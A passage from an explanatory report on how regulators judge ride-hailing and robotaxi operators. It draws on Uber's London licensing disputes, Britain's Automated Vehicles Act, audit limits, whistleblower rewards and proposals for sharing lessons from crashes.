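The next serious failure began within weeks of the 2018 ruling. A change to Uber's systems let people upload their own photographs to other drivers' accounts. Between August 2018 and January 2019, 24 drivers used this flaw to carry passengers on 14,788 trips. All the trips were uninsured, and TfL had previously revoked the licence of one of the drivers, according to TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019).

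Uber found the first case in autumn 2018 and sent TfL a form that did not mention fraud. Its engineers believed they had fixed the fault, but they had misunderstood the cause, so their first audit was too narrow and missed 13 drivers. Uber's London board did not hear of the problem until March 2019. In May, an update from Uber gave TfL the impression that the problem was solved, although the investigation was still under way.

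If Uber provided at least two million trips a month in London, the impostors drove fewer than one trip in 800. In response to the argument that this share was tiny, the court said that a company operating on such a scale needs better systems to control the risk. The same reasoning applies to a robotaxi fleet. Waymo's school-bus fault also came with a software update.

TfL hired the consultancy Cognizant to examine how Uber tested and released changes to its software. Cognizant rated these controls below the standard it would expect of such a company. In November 2019, TfL refused the licence because it was not confident that similar failures would not happen again, although it acknowledged that Uber had become more open and improved its leadership.

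Uber then tightened its controls and paid the accounting firm KPMG to review them. TfL had PA Consulting check KPMG's work. Both firms rated the maturity of Uber's controls at level 3, which PA Consulting considered fit for purpose. In September 2020 the judge, Tanweer Ikram, found that Uber had mishandled the photo fraud out of "misplaced optimism" and had not tried to conceal it. He granted the licence and ordered Uber to pay TfL's costs of £374,770.

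### Whether the refusals changed Uber

The London case is some of the best evidence that a licensing decision can change a company. After Transport for London (TfL) first refused it a licence, Uber stopped defending its past conduct, apologised, and rebuilt its London board. In its September 2019 *Uber London Limited licensing decision*, TfL credited the refusal with improving Uber's culture and governance. Laurel Powers-Freeling, the chair of Uber's London board, told the court in 2020 that the Cognizant review had sped up improvements and that some changes had been reactions to TfL.

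The effect on passenger safety is harder to establish. Uber's recorded breaches of licensing rules fell from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 4 in the second quarter of 2020. But far fewer people travelled in that last quarter, during London's first Covid lockdown, and the ruling gives no rate per trip. Uber had also begun its programme to eliminate breaches in February 2019, nine months before the second refusal. The impostor trips happened soon after the first set of reforms, so improving the board did not by itself improve control of the software.

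TfL's power to refuse Uber a licence probably mattered more than any one licence condition. Uber had to reapply every year or two and make the case that it had changed, with a large market at stake. A fine would not have given TfL the same opportunity to check. Tesla similarly changed its marketing in California when it risked losing its sales licence there.

### Complaints of assault

The London records show more about how Uber handled complaints against drivers than about how often drivers assaulted passengers. In April 2017 the Metropolitan Police told TfL that Uber had failed to report several allegations of serious and possibly criminal conduct. Uber argued that passengers should decide for themselves whether to go to the police, because this protected their privacy.

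After TfL asked for a review of past complaints, Uber examined 2,516 driver accounts and dismissed 452 drivers. TfL immediately suspended 221 drivers to protect the public. The review covered several kinds of misconduct, so these figures are not counts of assaults, but they suggest that Uber let many drivers keep working when it should have stopped them earlier. Uber then set up a system for reporting serious allegations to the police.

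Late in 2019 an audit found three more drivers who had kept working after complaints of sexual misconduct in 2016 and 2017. TfL told the court that the three had sexually assaulted passengers. Uber blamed human error, and its regional manager called the lapse "alarming". The court accepted that Uber had since fixed the problem, but TfL still doubted a complaints process that relied on several separate computer tools.

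A robotaxi has no driver who could assault a passenger, but its operator still has to decide what to do when someone reports that another passenger attacked them or that a stranger kept the car from moving. The London case is relevant because Uber's main failing there was how it acted on passengers' reports.

### When Uber sells a ride in another company's car

On 3 September 2026, Uber began offering London passengers rides in cars that use software from the British company Wayve. According to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026), TfL approved up to 15 cars for one year, and passengers can switch to an ordinary ride before the car arrives.

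The Wayve cars that Uber offers in London each have a licensed driver at the wheel, so they are not yet robotaxis. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that TfL licensed them as ordinary minicabs. Uber holds the operator's licence and takes the booking. The driver must be ready to take over and remains legally responsible for the car even while Wayve's software is driving. The driver therefore has to answer for the mistakes of software that someone else designed, much as Rafaela Vasquez did after the crash in Tempe.

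Passengers in Austin and Atlanta can book a driverless Waymo through Uber's app, but Waymo must file the recall if the driving system has a defect. Uber's record in London is therefore almost no guide to how safely the car will drive, though it is a better guide to how Uber might handle a complaint. For example, several passengers might tell Uber that their car dropped them beside a fast cycle lane. Their reports will prevent an injury only if Uber recognises the pattern and passes it to Waymo, which can change where the cars stop.

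A regulator could reduce this risk by making one company responsible for the whole service, or by examining every company that performs part of it. Britain has chosen a mixture of the two.

### Britain's test for self-driving companies

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates two roles. An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for keeping the vehicle driving safely and legally. A licensed operator is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys where nobody in the car is in charge. The Act requires the government to write rules that aim to ensure that companies in both roles are competent and have good repute and good financial standing.

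The government has not settled how to judge these qualities. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (December 2025), the Department for Transport asked for views on many of the Act's planned rules and suggested some possible evidence for judging companies in the first role.

To assess good repute, officials might look at criminal convictions, disciplinary action by regulators, and references. A test that relied mainly on convictions would miss a lot of misconduct. Cruise admitted filing a false crash report but was not convicted, because prosecutors deferred the case. The misleading letters about bookings that counted against Uber in London did not lead to a conviction either. TfL could still consider them because "fit and proper" is a broad phrase.

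Financial standing means having enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life, respond to regulators, and pay penalties and compensation. Officials could ask for audited accounts, credit ratings and details of any past insolvency. These checks address the problem Shavell described, in which a company takes too little care because it could never pay for the harm. They do not address the risk from a rich company whose chief executive earns more by expanding quickly.

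To show competence, a company might have to submit a safety management system that names the people responsible for each task. Officials could also consider how well it had complied with other licences.

None of these tests yet applies to a driverless service in Britain. The part of the Act on passenger permits came into force on 15 May 2026, without its civil penalties, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The government expects to bring the rest into force in late 2027. Taxi and minicab law does not apply to a service with one of the new permits, according to a Department for Transport consultation, so the "fit and proper" test would not apply either.

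Local licensing authorities keep some control in the meantime. Each one must consent before a driverless service that resembles a taxi or minicab can operate in its area, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). TfL could therefore still block a service in London. Permits last for five years at most. In *Expert comment*, Khastgir, a professor of vehicle safety at the University of Warwick, welcomed the regular reassessment that operators will face. Popa reported that no company in London had completed even the first stage of an application by early September 2026. There is therefore no evidence yet of how the scheme affects companies' conduct.

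### What an auditor checks

Britain's pilot scheme for driverless cars shows how officials can examine an operator. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets out the requirements. Some of them are listed below, with ways a company could meet them and still be unsafe.

| Subject | What assessors look for | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Evidence that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Evidence from older software or easier roads |
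| Safety management system | A documented system that stays in place throughout the pilot | Staff who ignore it when a launch is close |
| Faults during a journey | Written procedures, then a visit to watch staff use them | Staff who are more careful during the visit |
| Remote assistance | Staff who only advise the car, a reliable connection and a plan for losing it | Too few staff on a busy night |
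| Maintenance and software | Written procedures and evidence that staff follow them | Problems in records the company did not select |

Some of these requirements are stricter than US practice. Tesla's remote staff have steered cars in Texas, which would not be acceptable in a British pilot scheme. A British operator must also report some events within 24 hours, and the government expects these to include traffic offences as well as collisions. The requirements also cover contractors that do part of the operator's work, which should make it harder for a booking company and a software company to blame each other.

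The assessment draws heavily on a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, which has sections on the safety management system, the safety case and computer simulation. Countries had not adopted the regulation when the British guidance appeared on 31 March 2026, and the department warned that its position might change.

UL 4600, the safety-case standard used in the United States, lets companies set their own limit on risk. An auditor may therefore confirm that a company has met its limit without agreeing that the limit is low enough.

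### How a company could pass on paper

Before its car killed Elaine Herzberg, Uber's self-driving division had a written ban on using phones at the wheel. But supervisors seldom checked video for violations, and Uber recorded only the checks that found one. To discover this, an auditor would have had to ask for more than the policy, such as every video check from the previous month.

Sampling can miss rare problems even when a company cooperates. Uber had about 45,000 drivers in London, 24 of whom were involved in the photo fraud. An auditor who checked 1,000 drivers at random would have had a 42 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 24. The auditor would have done better to test whether someone could still change the photograph on an account, because one successful attempt would have exposed the flaw.

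The scope of an audit matters as much as its quality. KPMG examined how Uber managed software changes, which was the weakness Cognizant had found. A good result there did not show that Uber handled assault complaints well. A robotaxi company's cars could likewise keep driving into roadworks even if its remote assistance centre passed a thorough audit.

A company that pays for its own audit can usually choose the firm, the subject and whether to publish the result. TfL dealt with this by commissioning a second review of KPMG's findings. The two firms agreed, which made the findings much more credible. TfL's licensing director, Helen Chapman, still thought it was too early to know whether Uber's changes would last, since the company had made some only months before.

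An auditor can learn more about a company's culture from its decisions than from its documents. At a robotaxi company, the auditor could choose a few known faults and trace who learned of each one, when they told their managers, and how long the cars kept running. The auditor could also ask about the last three launches the company delayed for safety reasons. If it had never delayed one, the auditor would have good reason to look further, though the company might have been very well prepared.

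No study has compared robotaxi companies before and after such audits, so the evidence for them comes from examples. Uber improved its London software controls after Cognizant criticised them, and two firms confirmed the improvement. This is reasonable evidence that an audit can lead a company to correct a specific process when its licence depends on the result, but much weaker evidence that an audit would change a company that could ignore it without consequence.

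### Changes in US rules

The United States has no federal licence that an operator could lose for bad character, and federal oversight has become lighter in some respects. Aleksandar Bauranov writes in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that NHTSA's April 2025 framework for automated vehicles included the principle of "removing unnecessary regulatory barriers", and that the agency lost a quarter of its staff that year. He argues that states also use permissive rules to compete for companies, so the weakest rules effectively set the national standard.

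The loss of staff could affect safety more than the longer deadline for crash reports that NHTSA introduced in June 2025, because the agency needs people to read the reports and question the companies.

Starting in July 2026, a California law passed in 2024 lets police issue a notice to a company when they see its driverless car break a traffic law. These notices could give the state a record of dangerous driving that didn't cause a crash. California can already act on a company's conduct through its permits, as it did when it suspended Cruise and when it barred Waymo from freeways. Waymo also paused freeway rides in other states, which suggests that a permit decision can influence a company outside the regulator's territory.

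Crash-reporting rules have a less encouraging record. NHTSA's order required Cruise to describe what happened after the collision, but Cruise left that out of its report. The order did not prevent the omission, though it helped to punish it by giving prosecutors a false document on which to base a criminal charge.

### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees often know of a danger long before auditors do. Robbie Miller emailed a warning to Uber's executives five days before the Tempe crash, but the company kept testing. At Cruise, dozens of employees could read about the dragging in a chat channel within hours, yet the company did not correct its first report to NHTSA for a month.

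US law gives employees some incentive to report problems outside the company. Since 2015, NHTSA has been able to reward employees of carmakers and their suppliers whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. They can receive 10 to 30 per cent of what the agency collects, which would be $150,000 to $450,000 on a penalty the size of Cruise's $1.5 million. An engineer with valuable shares in the company might lose more than that by speaking up, and could also struggle to find another job in an industry with so few employers.

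Rewards of this kind also suit serious violations better than small worries. An engineer who has noticed that cars brake a little late at dusk may have no violation to report. Aviation has a separate system for such concerns, run by NASA. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to use it to report near misses confidentially and without fear of retribution. It has become an important source of aviation data, but its popularity does not show how many accidents it has prevented. Bauranov points out that robotaxi companies have no equivalent system.

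### Sharing the lessons of a crash

Bauranov's main proposal is that one company's failure should lead to changes at every company. He contrasts robotaxis with aviation, citing the response to Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice disabled its speed sensors and the pilots held the plane in a stall. Airlines around the world had to give pilots new training, Airbus replaced the sensors on two of its models, and other manufacturers tested theirs.

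No such process followed the Cruise crash. Cruise changed its own software so that a car would stay still after a similar collision. Eight months after the crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, tried to pull over, and pushed the barrier along the street, scraping five parked vehicles. In NHTSA's data, Bauranov found other cases where robotaxis kept moving after hitting a cyclist, a pedestrian or a pet.

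He proposes four changes:

- NHTSA would create a common set of categories for incidents, so that it could compare companies.
- Congress would let NHTSA order every operator to test for a dangerous behaviour that one operator's cars had shown, fix it if necessary, and prove that they had done so by a deadline.
- Companies would report near misses, sensor failures, emergency braking and remote takeovers as well as crashes.
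- Independent investigators would publish their analysis of some of the most significant incidents.

The second change, an order about behaviour, would make the most difference because it could apply to every company. A recall covers only vehicles with the same defect, and two companies that write their own software rarely have exactly the same defect. NHTSA could order every company to show what its cars do after they hit something they cannot identify, without telling engineers how to write the code. The US Federal Aviation Administration already gives airlines similar orders.

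Bauranov's historical evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. He reports that fatal accidents in US aviation fell from about 10 per 100 million miles in the 1930s to 0.1 in the 1970s. Engines, navigation and weather forecasting also improved greatly over that period, so shared investigations can account for only part of the fall. The response to a single crash, such as that of Flight 447, is better evidence that sharing changes what companies do, because the new training and sensors followed directly from the investigators' findings.

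Sharing would help less when a company repeats its own mistake. Waymo knew from the spring of 2026 that its cars could drive into closed freeway lanes, and they did so again in the autumn. Waymo provides more than 95 per cent of US robotaxi rides, by Bauranov's estimate, so it would probably supply most of the lessons while its smaller rivals received most of the benefit. It might reasonably object to that, but it also has the most to lose if a rival's crash turns the public against all robotaxis.

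Broader reporting could also make careful companies look worse, because they would find and report more near misses. Keeping the reports confidential would avoid that but would prevent the public from checking whether a company had told the truth.

### Cost, delay and judgements of character

All these measures cost money, and large companies can pay more easily than small ones. The £374,770 that Uber paid towards TfL's legal costs was trivial for Uber but could be a serious expense for a start-up with a dozen cars. Large companies can also hire people to write the documents that assessors want to see. If rules kept out every operator except two or three rich ones, passengers might pay more, and the remaining companies would worry less about losing them.

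The British government has suggested that the financial test could vary with the size of the service, and that a company might rely on insurance or an overdraft instead of cash. Insurance seems better because it ensures that victims receive compensation without requiring the company to be rich. An operator should also need less evidence to run ten cars at low speed in one district than to run a thousand across a city.

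Delay does more harm if the cars are safer than human drivers. Its effect also depends on whether the company can operate while it waits for a decision. TfL and the court took about 16 months to resolve Uber's 2017 application, and Uber carried passengers throughout, so Londoners bore the risk of the delay. If a robotaxi company needs a permit before its first ride, delay harms the company and anyone its cars would have protected. Regulators can reduce both problems by starting with a short permit for a small fleet and extending it as evidence builds up.

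The objection that character is too vague to judge has some force. Twice in the Uber case, officials and magistrates reached opposite results within a year of each other. Gouriet and Holland, who represented the taxi drivers' association against Uber in court, stressed the "catalogue of breaches" during the 15-month licence in *Uber and the fit and proper person test*. Taxi drivers compete with Uber, and a vague test gives competitors plenty to argue about. The group that challenged the licence in the High Court also alleged bias, because of reported business links between Uber and the chief magistrate's husband. She said she had not known of any connection, and the challenge failed (Local Government Lawyer, *London cabbies fail in High Court challenge to grant of 15-month*).

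The decisions were more consistent than they look. Uber accepted in 2018 that TfL's first refusal had been right, and in 2020 it did not argue that the second had been wrong. The courts reached a different result from TfL mainly because they judged the company months later, after it had changed. TfL and the courts also had to give reasons, which Uber could challenge with its own evidence.

A stricter rule would be more predictable but not necessarily fairer. If any criminal conviction disqualified an operator, Uber would have lost its licence in 2019 over two uninsured drivers, while Greyball and the misleading letters would not have counted. A regulator could instead publish a list of the conduct it will consider, such as false reports, slow corrections and retaliation against staff, and explain how much weight it gave each.
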